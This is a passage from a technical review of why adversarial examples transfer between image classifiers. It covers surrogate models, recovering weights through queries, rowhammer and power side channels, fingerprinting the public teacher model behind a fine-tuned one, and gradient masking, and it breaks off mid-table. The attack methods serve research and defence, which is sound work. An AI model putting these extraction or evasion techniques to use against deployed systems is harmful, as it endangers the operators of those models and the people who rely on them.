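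None of these experiments measured weight distances either. Adversarial examples usually transferred better from surrogates with the target's architecture, but this doesn't show that similar weights matter. Architecture also influences which patterns a network learns easily, and two networks can learn the same patterns without having similar weights. They may do so even if neither is trained on the other's answers, since adversarial examples also transfer between models trained independently on similar data.

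## Experiments with models trained independently of the target

An attacker can also train a surrogate on their own data without querying the target. This is the hardest test for the view that transfer depends on similar weights, because the surrogate starts from different random weights and isn't trained on the target's answers. Even if both networks learned the same features, the neurons that represent them would almost certainly be ordered differently.

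If adversarial examples transfer between independently trained models, the raw weights don't need to match. The weights could still be similar up to symmetry if both models have the same architecture. Testing pairs with different architectures rules this out, because the distance between their weights isn't defined.

### Separate training data

The earliest evidence comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as one of the first two, on the other half. They searched for the smallest change to each test image that made each network misclassify it, then showed the changed images to the other two networks. They repeated the test with larger changes, raising the typical change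 per pixel from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table gives the share of changed images that the target misclassified. The networks already misclassified about 2% of the unmodified images.

| What surrogate and target shared | Smallest changes | Enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, but not layer sizes | 6.3% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Layer sizes, but not training images | 5.9% and 8.2% | 27% and 43% |
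| Neither | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Adversarial examples transferred best between the two networks that had different layer sizes but the same training images. Using the same layer sizes but different images helped little, if at all. The experiment used only three small networks, and no pair shared both images and layer sizes, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if transfer depended on similar weights.

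The size of the change to the input mattered as much as the choice of surrogate. One surrogate's adversarial examples fooled another network in 6.3% of cases when they barely crossed the surrogate's decision boundary, and in 96% of cases when the changes were enlarged.

In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained all models on the same images. One was a heavily regularised linear classifier that misclassified 20% of test digits. Its adversarial examples fooled two networks with hidden layers in 48.1% and 47% of cases, while examples made for each of those networks fooled the other in only 6.6% and 20.3%. The linear classifier's examples changed the images more than twice as much, which probably explains much of the difference. But random noise more than twice as large as those changes gave the same networks an error rate of at most 5%.

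### Models of different kinds

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the test to other kinds of classifier in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST digits, and measured how often one model misclassified adversarial examples made on another of the same kind. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of these examples and neural networks at least 49%. Transfer was weaker among support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

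Similar weights are a plausible explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between logistic regressions. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regressions trained to separate threes from sevens on different subsets of MNIST. They ended up with similar weights, and therefore similar adversarial examples. But similar weights and similar behaviour are nearly the same thing for linear models, so we can't tell from the high transfer rate which of the two matters for transfer.

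Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow tested transfer between different kinds of model by training one of each kind on the same 50,000 digits. In one of the highest results, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made on a logistic regression. Both models were linear, so their weights may have been similar. But a decision tree, which has no such weights, misclassified 87.42% of the same examples.

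The neural network misclassified the fewest examples, between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on their source, while the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%. Some of the low rates may be due to weak attacks. The method for attacking decision trees changed inputs by an average of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on the other models. The tree was still much easier to fool than the neural network, which suggests that the target's own weakness can matter more than its similarity to the surrogate.

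### Five ImageNet networks

Models trained on MNIST might share adversarial examples only because the digits are simple and there are few ways to recognise them. Liu and colleagues therefore downloaded five networks already trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and attacked them using 100 images. Three of the networks were ResNets of different depths, and the others were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet.

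They measured the size of a perturbation by its root mean square, the typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows their untargeted results, converted to transfer rates. The single-surrogate results cover all pairs of different networks. When four networks serve as surrogates, the target is the fifth.

| Attack | Surrogates | Typical change | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
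| Untargeted | One | 1.2 to 1.6 | 0% to 16% |
| Untargeted | One | 22.5 to 23.8 | 61% to 95% |
| Untargeted | Four | 17.2 to 17.8 | 94% to 100% |
| Targeted | One | 22.9 to 23.6 | 0% to 4% |
| Targeted | Four | 29.7 to 31.1 | 11% to 46% |

Random noise with a typical change of 23.6 caused errors on only 14% to 33% of images, so image degradation alone does not explain the success of the untargeted attacks. Examples did not clearly transfer better between models from the same architecture family. Those made on VGG-16 fooled the three ResNets in 78% to 83% of cases, while those made on one ResNet fooled the other ResNets in 77% to 87%.

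Targeted attacks from one surrogate almost always failed, even when Liu and colleagues raised the typical change to about 31. Larger changes alone were not enough, so the improvement with four surrogates came from using more models. The attack looked for an image for which the four networks' average probability of the chosen label was high. It succeeded on 38% to 46% of images against the ResNets, 24% against VGG-16 and 11% against GoogLeNet. Every attack on a ResNet used the other two ResNets as surrogates, so related architectures may help with targeted attacks, though GoogLeNet may simply be harder to attack.

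Targeted transfer is harder because models that misclassify many of the same altered images often give them different wrong labels. When a one-step untargeted attack on VGG-16 fooled two networks at once, they gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases.

### Why nearly perpendicular gradients can still transfer

Liu and colleagues also measured gradient alignment between the five networks. The average cosine similarity was 0.01 to 0.04, so they describe the gradients as almost orthogonal. This seems to contradict the idea that aligned gradients explain transfer, since an attack can succeed while following a gradient nearly perpendicular to the target's.

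Part of the answer is that a cosine of 0.02 is well above the roughly 0.003 typical of random directions in images this large. Random cosines are also negative as often as positive, so their average over 100 images would be less than 0.001. The networks' gradients therefore share a small but real component.

The perturbations were also large. With a cosine of 0.02, a transfer attack has 2% of the first-order effect of a white-box attack of the same size, so a typical perturbation of 23.5 has about the same first-order effect as one of 0.47 along the target's own gradient. That is less than the 1.2 to 1.6 that Liu and colleagues used to fool each network directly, though they did not look for the smallest perturbation that would work. The linear approximation may therefore explain some of the transfer, but probably not all of it.

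The rest of the transfer may come from how the models behave further from the image. For one photograph, Liu and colleagues mapped five networks' decision boundaries on a plane that contained VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundaries were close together, and all the networks reached theirs sooner along the gradient than along the random direction. They also reached a boundary quickly when the image moved the opposite way along the gradient, which should have made VGG-16 more confident in the right answer. At that distance, the gradient at the original image no longer describes the loss well, so two models can have nearly perpendicular gradients at the image and still make errors in the same region around it.

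A small common component would also help explain why attacking several surrogates works better. Suppose every network's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all networks share and a part of its own, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. If any two gradients have a cosine of $\rho$, the average gradient of $k$ surrogates has a cosine with the target's gradient of

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}}.$$

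With $\rho = 0.02$, using four surrogates instead of one raises the cosine from 0.02 to 0.039. This nearly doubles the attack's effect on the target, even though the surrogates' weights are no closer to the target's. Averaging cancels some of what is specific to each surrogate and keeps what they share, which may include the dataset features that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

### The same models under better attacks

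Targeted transfer from a single surrogate has improved a lot since 2016. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a standard targeted attack on a DenseNet-121 made a VGG-16 output the chosen label in 11.3% of cases. Optimising the finished adversarial examples further and averaging the versions produced along the way raised this rate to 50.3%.

Neither model changed between the two tests, so the distance between their weights and the agreement between their answers stayed the same. The improvement of 39 percentage points came entirely from the attack. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor attack as much as a poor surrogate. The same refinement, applied to a stronger starting attack from a ResNet-50, improved transfer to a DenseNet-121 by only about ten percent but nearly doubled transfer to an Inception-v3.

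*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) catalogues over a hundred transfer attacks. Some change how they use the gradient, some transform the image at each step, and some combine several surrogates.

The type of surrogate still matters. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* compares convolutional surrogates with two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. In some of its untargeted tests, attacks from the transformers had significantly higher average success rates. The paper suggests that the two kinds of network extract information from images differently. If so, attacks transfer better when the surrogate processes images in a suitable way, which it can do without having weights like the target's.

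### When one particular example has to work

A transfer rate is an average over many images, but Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, asked whether an attacker can know in advance that one particular adversarial example will work. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images, varying only the random starting weights. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets.

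Katzir and Elovici used each of the two surrogates to make 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 test images. They used the same attack settings for both, so every example from one surrogate had a counterpart from the other. When they tried the examples on the targets, two counterparts had the same outcome (both fooled the target or neither did) in 80% of cases for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer.

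Much of this consistency comes from examples that fooled none of the targets. When Katzir and Elovici excluded them, the figures fell to 27% for untargeted examples and 14% for targeted ones, so the choice of surrogate usually changed the result for the remaining examples. Because the excluded cases all count as matching outcomes, the two sets of figures imply that they made up about 73% of the untargeted cases and 79% of the targeted ones.

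In about a fifth of all cases, the same training procedure with different random starting weights would have turned a success into a failure, or the reverse. This may not matter much to an attacker who sends thousands of images, because the gains and losses can average out, but it matters a great deal to one who has only one attempt. Such an attacker can check an example on a second surrogate, but still doesn't know the target's random starting weights. Katzir and Elovici give the example of a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low. They conclude that transfer attacks pose little threat when failure has serious consequences for the attacker.

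That conclusion depends partly on their attack, which produces examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. Experiments by Szegedy and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues show how much transfer can improve with larger changes. Transfer also depends on the starting image. In a similar experiment on MNIST, the share of targets fooled varied much less among examples made from the same image (standard deviation 0.02) than across all examples (0.18). An attacker who can choose the image therefore has another advantage, but the person at the airport has to use their own face.

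These results do not establish that similar weights help, because Katzir and Elovici did not measure weight distances, and a different random start changes a network's behaviour as well as its weights. In their MNIST experiments, the average adversarial example fooled only 8% of 100 targets that had the surrogate's architecture and training data, but 74% of 100 random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no comparable weights. The forests were probably easier to fool in general, but the comparison shows that a target almost identical to the surrogate in design can be harder to attack than a completely different one.

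### What querying the target adds

If adversarial examples transfer between independently trained models, an attacker may not need to copy the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* argues that copying still helps, because an attacker who trains a model independently relies partly on luck. An attacker who can query the target can improve the transfer rate by putting more effort into learning the target's decision boundary.

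In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on how much a target's answers reveal. They gave an attacker part of the target's own training data and trained surrogates on the same inputs, using either the target's full probabilities, the target's labels alone or the true labels. The tasks were CIFAR-10 and MNLI, which involves classifying how the meanings of two sentences are related.

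All three surrogates reached nearly the same accuracy, and those trained on the target's answers generally learned no faster. With half of the CIFAR-10 training data, the attacker reached 92.09% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.54%. Shafran and colleagues conclude that an attacker with enough suitable data mostly uses the target to label that data and learns little else about its decision boundary.

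The target's answers helped more when the attacker had little data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and additional queries on random images, a surrogate reached 26.43% accuracy when trained on labels and 47.24% when trained on probabilities. With 10% of the training images, it reached 81.31% and 82.56%.

However, these experiments measured only accuracy, not transfer or agreement with the target. The target had also been trained on these images and probably classified nearly all of them correctly, so its labels would have been almost identical to the true ones. The test is weak evidence about queries on perturbed images near the decision boundary. Juuti and colleagues found that a target's probabilities can improve transfer even when agreement hardly changes.

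Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained each of their independent logistic regressions on 10,000 labelled digits and got transfer rates above 94%. The logistic regression they trained by querying Amazon's model reached 96.19% against it with only 100 digits and 800 queries. The targets were different, so the comparison is rough, but querying seems to have greatly reduced the data the attacker needed while raising the transfer rate only slightly.

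The gain from training on the target's answers may be larger for neural networks. Adversarial examples transferred between independently trained networks at least 49% of the time, compared with about 79% and 84% for the two surrogates trained on MetaMind's answers. But the targets and architectures differed, and 49% is the lowest rate for any pair of networks, not the average.

Even when a surrogate is trained on the target's answers, much of its similarity to the target may come from something else. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) reports high agreement between the target and surrogates already trained on ImageNet, even when the target had a different architecture and had been trained from scratch. To isolate the effect of the answers, an experiment would have to give two surrogates the same inputs and starting weights, train one on the target's answers and the other on the true labels,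 and attack the target with adversarial examples made on each. Shafran and colleagues compared the labels in this way but measured only the surrogates' accuracy.

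## Experiments with surrogates built from recovered weights

Some attacks build a surrogate by recovering some or all of the target's weights, instead of training it to imitate the target's answers. If similar weights help adversarial examples transfer, the effect should be clearest with these surrogates. Their adversarial examples transfer very well, in some cases working as well as a white-box attack. But these surrogates also behave more like the target, so it is again hard to separate the effect of similar weights from that of similar behaviour.

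### Solving for the weights of a small network

The slope of a ReLU network's output changes where a neuron switches on or off, and an attacker can use these points to recover that neuron's incoming weights up to scale. Jagielski and colleagues used this to build a practical attack on networks with one hidden layer. The attack requires access to the target's logits as 64-bit numbers and a hidden layer with fewer neurons than the network has inputs.

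The main steps also work on the small network used earlier to illustrate symmetries,

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2).$$

The attacker looks for a fold along a straight line through the input space, for example by holding $x_2$ at 1 and varying $x_1$. Around $x_1 = -4$ the output is flat at 0. At $x_1 = -1$ it is 2 and rises with a slope of 2. These two straight pieces, when extended, meet at $x_1 = -2$, where the output should be 0. A query at that point returns 0, so there is very likely exactly one fold between −4 and −1, at −2. Any other output would mean that the interval contains several folds, and the attacker would have to search a shorter interval. The test takes five queries, whereas repeatedly halving the interval would take another query for every extra bit of precision.

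At the fold, the attacker measures how much the slope changes in each input direction. The change is 2 along $x_1$ and 4 along $x_2$, so the second incoming weight is twice as large as the first in magnitude. When both inputs move together, the slope changes by 6. It would change by 2 if the weights had opposite signs, so they have the same sign.

This leaves (1, 2) and (−1, −2), which switch at the same line. The attacker can find which side of the line the neuron is active on with a few more queries at inputs that keep all other hidden neurons at zero. Once the attacker has done this for every hidden neuron, the output is a linear function of known quantities, and least squares gives the output weights.

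Jagielski and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST classifiers with 12,500 to 100,000 parameters. It needed about 150,000 queries for the smallest and 1.2 million for the largest, and it recovered the first layer's weights to an average precision of 23 bits. For classifiers with up to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with their targets on every test digit. At 100,000 parameters, they agreed on 99.98% of the digits.

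The errors came from about one slope measurement in 10,000. A wrong slope gives a wrong weight and therefore a wrong bias, which affects the neuron on every input. In the worst case, agreement fell to 80%. To fix this, a hybrid version of the attack keeps the recovered incoming weights and uses gradient descent to learn the whole output layer and a correction to the biases. This raised worst-case agreement to 99.75% and extended the attack to networks with 400,000 parameters, where agreement was 99.31%.

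Jagielski and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on the hybrid copies with 20 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The transfer rate was 100% at every network size, even for the largest MNIST networks, whose copies classified about 69 of the 10,000 test digits differently from the target.

Transfer did not require similar raw weights, because the attack recovers neurons in whatever order it finds the inputs where they switch on or off, and rescales each one so that its first incoming weight is 1.

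The experiment has no comparison surrogate, so it doesn't show how much the recovered weights contributed. These targets had no defence against adversarial examples, and a trained surrogate might also have done well. Juuti and colleagues reached 99.4% against the simplest of their MNIST networks with a surrogate that started from random weights, although they allowed changes to the images two and a half times as large.

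### Deeper networks and less precise answers

Extending the attack to deeper networks is difficult for three reasons. A fold might belong to any layer, and the attacker has to work out which. Neurons beyond the first layer receive their inputs from other neurons, so the attacker can control those inputs only indirectly. Small numerical errors in the first layer also grow with each subsequent layer.

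Later work has overcome some of these obstacles. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov published a cryptanalytic attack, which treats the weights like a secret key. Canales-Martínez and colleagues followed in 2024 with an attack that runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the network. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a polynomial-time attack that needs only labels. Although labels don't reveal slopes, an attacker can use them to locate the decision boundary, which bends wherever it crosses a fold.

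A polynomial-time attack does not contradict the proof that some networks take exponentially many queries to copy, because any efficient attack depends on its target not being one of those networks.

According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), these attacks still rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on relatively small or simple networks. Many deployed models compute with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2. If the output is near 1 and its slope is 2, moving the input by 0.0001 should change the output by 0.0002. Rounding to 16 bits usually erases that change, so the attacker measures a slope of zero.

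An attacker can get around these limits by measuring the hardware as well as the model's answers. According to Qaiss and colleagues, Coqueret and co-workers extended cryptanalytic extraction in 2026 to networks that are not fully connected, using electromagnetic measurements to find out whether individual neurons were on or off.

### Reading part of the weights from memory

Attacks that use such measurements are called side-channel attacks. They require more than black-box access, so their success does not show what an attacker could do with queries alone. But they let researchers directly vary how much of the target's weights a surrogate contains. A recovered weight also has the same position and scale in the surrogate as in the target, so researchers can compare the two models without first aligning their neurons.

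*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) uses rowhammer to read weights from a computer's memory. Rapidly and repeatedly accessing a row of memory cells can flip weak cells in the neighbouring row from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Whether a weak cell flips depends on the bits stored directly above and below it. The attacker gets some of the target's weights placed next to a weak cell in the attacker's own memory, repeatedly accesses the rows around that cell, and infers the neighbouring bit from whether the cell flips.

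The targets stored each weight as an 8-bit number. After 4,000 rounds of the attack on a ResNet-18, Rakin and colleagues had recovered the most significant bit of about 90% of the weights and all eight bits of 55% to 63% of them. The most significant bit shows whether a weight is negative, and each further bit halves the range in which the weight can lie.

The surrogate has the target's architecture, and its training treats three groups of weights differently:

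- Fully recovered weights keep their exact values throughout.
- Partly recovered weights start in the middle of their possible range. A penalty pulls them towards the middle during most of the training, and any weight that leaves its range is moved back to the edge.
- Unknown weights start at random and train as usual.

The attacker trains the surrogate on labelled images from about 8% of the target's training set and sees none of the target's answers. Rakin and colleagues compared these surrogates with one that had only the target's architecture and the same images. They crafted adversarial examples with PGD, changing each pixel by up to 0.031, and reported the share that the target still classified correctly. A lower number therefore means a stronger attack. These are the results for two CIFAR-10 targets:

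| Recovered information | Agreement, ResNet-18 | Accuracy under attack, ResNet-18 | Agreement, VGG-11 | Accuracy under attack, VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 73.6% | 62.6% | 71.5% | 62.1% |
| Top bits, 1,500 rounds | 78.2% | 54.8% | 74.0% | 58.3% |
| All recovered bits, 1,500 rounds | 77.1% | 54.5% | 73.2% | 63.5% |
| Top bits, 3,000 rounds | 87.0% | 12.5% | 78.5% | 37.6% |
| All recovered bits, 3,000 rounds | 87.5% | 5.7% | 82.7% | 35.9% |
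| Top bits, 4,000 rounds | 90.6% | 2.2% | 80.4% | 26.4% |
| All recovered bits, 4,000 rounds | 90.6% | 1.9% | 86.6% | 17.2% |
| All weights (white-box attack) | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 4.6% |

Adversarial examples transferred much better as the attacker learned more of the weights. For the ResNet-18, an attacker who knew little more than which weights were negative did almost as well as one with white-box access. Ordinary training set the sizes of the surrogate's weights within the permitted range, so they did not have to be very close to the target's.

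Agreement rose along with transfer, so these results alone can't separate the effect of similar weights from that of similar behaviour. With a ResNet-34 target, after 3,000 rounds, the surrogate built from all recovered bits agreed with the target less often than the one built from top bits alone (86.1% versus 88.2%), but its attacks worked slightly better, leaving the target with 5.3% accuracy instead of 7.6%. The same happened after 4,000 rounds, with an even smaller difference. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so this is weak evidence that weight information helped beyond its effect on agreement.

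Traffic signs show a larger contrast between the effect of recovered weights on agreement with the target and their effect on attacks. A surrogate with only the target's architecture agreed with the target on 98.0% of unmodified test images, and adding recovered weight bits raised this only to 98.8%. But the target's accuracy under attack fell from 68.3% with the first surrogate to 43.5% with the second.

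Similar weights can affect the attack only through the surrogate's outputs and input gradients, so this result doesn't mean that they help independently of behaviour. More likely, the recovered weights made the surrogate behave more like the target on inputs outside the test set. Measuring gradient alignment could have tested this explanation, but Rakin and colleagues did not measure it.

After 1,500 rounds against VGG-11, using all the recovered bits gave a slightly weaker attack than using none. Rakin and colleagues suggest that the penalty was too strict when so little was known about the weights. Setting a weight to the middle of its possible range puts it closer to the true value on average than a random guess would, but a network of such weights won't necessarily work well.

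The comparison surrogate was also weak, because it had only a small share of the training images. Rakin and colleagues list another black-box attack on a ResNet-18 that used a surrogate with a different architecture, Inception-V1, and reduced the target's accuracy to 20.5%. If the two attacks are comparable, a better surrogate with none of the target's weights would achieve about two-thirds of the improvement they attribute to *DeepSteal*.

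### Reading weights from power consumption

Qaiss and colleagues simulated a different side channel, the power a chip uses while it runs the model. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs one at a time:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i, \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

Each time the running sum $z$ changes, some of the bits that store it flip, and the chip's power use depends on how many. The attacker measures power use while the chip processes many images, and the measurements for one image are called a trace. An attacker who knows the input $x_i$ and the current sum can try every plausible value of $w_i$, predict the number of bit flips for each image, and keep the value whose predictions correlate best with the traces. The attacker then moves on to the next weight, and after finishing a layer, computes the inputs to the next one.

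The study gave the attacker noise-free measurements and knowledge of the architecture. The main target was an eight-layer network with about 550,000 weights, which classified CIFAR-10 with 84.45% accuracy in 16-bit arithmetic. Even with 150,000 traces, the attack did not recover every weight exactly, whereas the same method recovers the key of AES, a standard encryption algorithm, from fewer than ten.

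The main reason is rounding. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.008 apart. If the running sum is 8, adding a product of 0.002 leaves it at 8, and so does adding 0.003, which a slightly different weight might produce. Both weights then cause the same bit flips, so the attacker can't use that image to tell them apart.

Very small errors in a weight often disappear during the network's computation. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in the fourth convolutional layer by the smallest possible step, and in over 80% of cases the running sum was identical to the original again after a few more additions. ReLUs remove further errors because they set all negative numbers to zero, including slightly wrong ones.

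An inexact copy was therefore enough. The attack needs 5,000 traces to produce one as accurate as the target if power use reflects the number of bits that flip, and 20,000 if it reflects the number of bits set to 1.

More traces did not always give a better copy. With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, accuracy fell sharply because the attack had reversed the signs of all the weights leading to an output neuron. The inputs to that layer are never negative, so reversing all the signs changes only the sign of the running sum and hardly affects the measurements. The copy then consistently misclassified the corresponding class. A systematic error like this in the output layer can do more harm than thousands of tiny errors, but a few labelled images per class are enough to find and correct it.

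Qaiss and colleagues next attacked the original network with adversarial examples crafted on the corrected copies, using 75 steps of PGD and changing each pixel by up to 5/255. Examples from the 5,000-trace copy were as successful as a white-box attack, and so were those from the 20,000-trace copy under the alternative assumption about power use. Examples from a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10 without recovered weights were less successful.

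This study provides the clearest evidence that approximately correct weights are enough for transfer. It also shows that the closeness of two sets of weights is hard to measure. The study counts the weights that match bit for bit, so it treats an error in the last bit the same as a reversed sign. A distance between the weights would distinguish the two errors.

### Inactive weights and partly recovered networks

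VGG-11, which has 11 layers and about 9.7 million weights, was harder to recover. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, but earlier attacks measured each weight at only one position. At some positions a weight's input is almost always zero, which reveals nothing about the weight. When Qaiss and colleagues measured each weight at the position where its input varied most, their copy matched the target's accuracy of 92.78%.

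It did so even though many weights in the second-to-last layer were wrong. That layer is fully connected, so the attacker has only one input through which to recover each weight, rather than a choice of many positions. If that input was zero for every image, the attacker could not recover the weight, but the weight's value did not affect the output for those images. Unlike the constructed dead neurons described earlier, these inactive weights occurred in an ordinary trained network. However, the reported accuracy covers only natural images. A perturbed image could in principle activate one of these inputs, and the copy and the target would then respond differently.

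The attack on a third target, a 21-layer ResNet-18, failed in the second-to-last layer even with 200,000 traces, and the computation cost more than $5,000. The number of traces needed generally grows quickly with depth. For VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. An attacker with a limited budget can therefore accurately recover only the first few layers.

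To test whether such a partial copy is useful, Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers of each network, replaced the rest with random weights and fine-tuned the result on labelled CIFAR-10 images until its accuracy was within 1.1 percentage points of the target's. They then attacked the target with the same PGD settings as before. For each number of recovered layers, they trained three surrogates and reported the median success rate. As the number of recovered layers decreased, the transfer rate fell towards that of an ordinary surrogate.

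All these surrogates were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the difference. A larger training set can't explain it either, since surrogates with more recovered layers needed fewer images to reach the required accuracy. The experiment is therefore a better test than most of whether similar weights help.

This experiment does not separate the effect of similar weights from that of information about the target's function. The comparison surrogate was trained on CIFAR-10 labels rather than the target's predictions, while the other surrogates contained whole layers of the target, which carry much information about how it responds to inputs. An attacker might get some of that information from queries. A fairer comparison would be to train the ordinary surrogate on the target's predictions, including those on perturbed images, until both surrogates agreed with the target equally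 often on such images. If adversarial examples from the surrogate with recovered layers still transferred better, the weights would be providing something that agreement does not capture, most likely the target's input gradients.

All these results come from noise-free simulations, and recovering a modern network's weights in this way is not yet practical. Even a little noise raised the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network by about two orders of magnitude. At a noise level estimated from earlier physical experiments, 12.24 million traces recovered the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0 with a bitwise accuracy of only 33.9%, and the second with 1.74%.

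### Surrogates with a shared public ancestor

An attacker can often get some of the target's weights much more easily by downloading them. Many developers adapt a public model (the teacher) to their own task. The adapted model (the student) reuses the teacher's early layers and adds new layers that turn their output into class scores. The developer may leave the reused layers unchanged or fine-tune some of them.

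If the reused layers stay frozen, the student computes

$$S(x) = C\big(F_T(x)\big),$$

where $F_T$ stands for the teacher's layers and $C$ for the new ones. Whenever two inputs have the same features, $F_T(x') = F_T(x)$, the student must give them the same output, whatever the weights in $C$. Suppose the teacher reduces two inputs to the single feature $x_1 + 2x_2$. The inputs (1, 2) and (5, 0) both give 5, so no student built on this teacher can distinguish them.

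An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about $C$. Given an image $x$ and an image $x_t$ from the target class, they look for a small change $\delta$ that brings $F_T(x+\delta)$ as close as possible to $F_T(x_t)$. If the remaining distance is $r$ and the student's logits change by at most $K$ per unit of distance between features, each logit for $x+\delta$ lies within $Kr$ of the corresponding logit for $x_t$. The attack is therefore certain to succeed if the student's logit for the target class at $x_t$ exceeds every other logit by more than $2Kr$. This holds however much the weights in $C$ differ from those in any surrogate.

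The attacker has to know which teacher the student came from. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) identify the teacher from the student's labels alone, whereas an earlier method by Wang and colleagues needed the student's class probabilities. For each candidate teacher, Chen and colleagues start with a uniform grey image and change it until the teacher computes nearly the same features for it as for a real photograph, though to a person it can look like an abstract pattern. They send both images to the student and check whether it gives them the same label. After repeating this with many photographs, they choose the teacher whose pairs most often get matching labels.

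In tests on 126 students with frozen teacher layers, built from seven public teachers for six tasks, the method identified the right teacher every time with 100 pairs per teacher, or 700 queries for all seven candidates. Fifty pairs per teacher were already enough.

Two of the seven teachers were AlexNets trained by different organisations, so the method does not rely on architecture alone. Models with similar architectures could also respond very differently. When Chen and colleagues sent pairs made on a VGG-19 to 100-class students of a VGG-16, only 4% to 13% of the pairs received matching labels. The figure was 66% to 86% for students that only distinguished dogs from cats, but with only two labels, two unrelated images will often get the same one.

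Each synthetic image is a kind of targeted adversarial example. The attacker crafts it on the teacher, and it works if the student gives it the same label as the photograph. The share of matching pairs is not comparable with an ordinary transfer rate because the task is much easier when there is no limit on the change and the synthetic image does not have to resemble a natural image of another class.

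The results show that two models can make the same unusual errors when they share only some of their weights, but which weights they share matters more than how many. An attack that manipulates features both models compute in the same way can transfer even if the student differs from its teacher in every weight of its final layers and recognises different classes. When Chen and colleagues removed the last two blocks of the teacher's layers from the students, the method identified only 65.9% of the teachers, although the students still shared the earlier blocks. Early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, while later ones respond to more complex patterns specific to the teacher.

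Chen and colleagues found that identification generally became less accurate as the developer fine-tuned more blocks. The effect was strongest in three architectures with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages from the training data. Fine-tuning on new images updates these averages, which can shift the features considerably even if the other weights barely change. Two models with a common ancestor and similar weights can therefore compute different features.

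Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found fine-tuned models more prone to transferable adversarial examples. A surrogate fine-tuned from the same teacher may therefore have an advantage over one trained from scratch. An attacker needs only a download and a few hundred queries to identify that teacher.

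## Experiments in which a closer copy attacks worse

An attacker with the target's exact weights can fail where an attacker with a cruder model succeeds. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they work only if it points towards a wrong answer. Some models are easy to fool, but their gradients don't lead to adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking.

### A target with no slope

Suppose a target rounds each of its two inputs to the nearest 0.1, computes the score $x_1 + 2x_2$, and answers A if the score is above 0.4 and B otherwise. For the input (0.2, 0.2) the score is 0.6, so the answer is A. A very small change to either input is rounded away, so the gradient there is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original input even though it uses the target's exact weights.

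Another attacker has a surrogate that computes $2x_1 + 3x_2$ without rounding. Its weights are wrong, but its gradient is (2, 3), so FGSM with a budget of 0.1 lowers both inputs to 0.1. The target gives (0.1, 0.1) a score of 0.3 and classifies it as B.

Adversarial examples that fool an exact copy always transfer, but FGSM finds none on this copy. A transfer rate that counts only examples that fool the surrogate would not show this failure.

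Rounding is one of several ways to mask a gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls gradients shattered when a defence makes them incorrect or non-existent, as rounding does. Other defences randomise the input or the network, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. A defence can also feed a network's output back into it many times. This works like an extremely deep network, whose gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously.

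### Masking that a model learns

A model can also learn to mask its gradient. In adversarial training, the developer adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. FGSM makes these examples with a single gradient step, which takes little compute. But *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on single-step examples can end in a degenerate solution, where the loss curves so sharply very close to the training images that the gradient there no longer describes the loss slightly further away.

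A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Let $d$ be the change to an input and $s(d)$ the target's score for the correct class, with a wrong answer whenever $s$ is negative. The score is 1 at $d = 0$. It rises with a slope of 10 between $d = -0.01$ and $d = 0.01$, and falls with a slope of 10 everywhere else. The narrow strip in the middle reverses the gradient but moves the decision boundary only from 0.10 to 0.12. A smooth surrogate has the same downward slope but no strip. With a budget of 0.2, the attacks end as follows:

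| Attack | Final change $d$ | Target's score | Target fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the target's own gradient | −0.2 | 2.8 | No |
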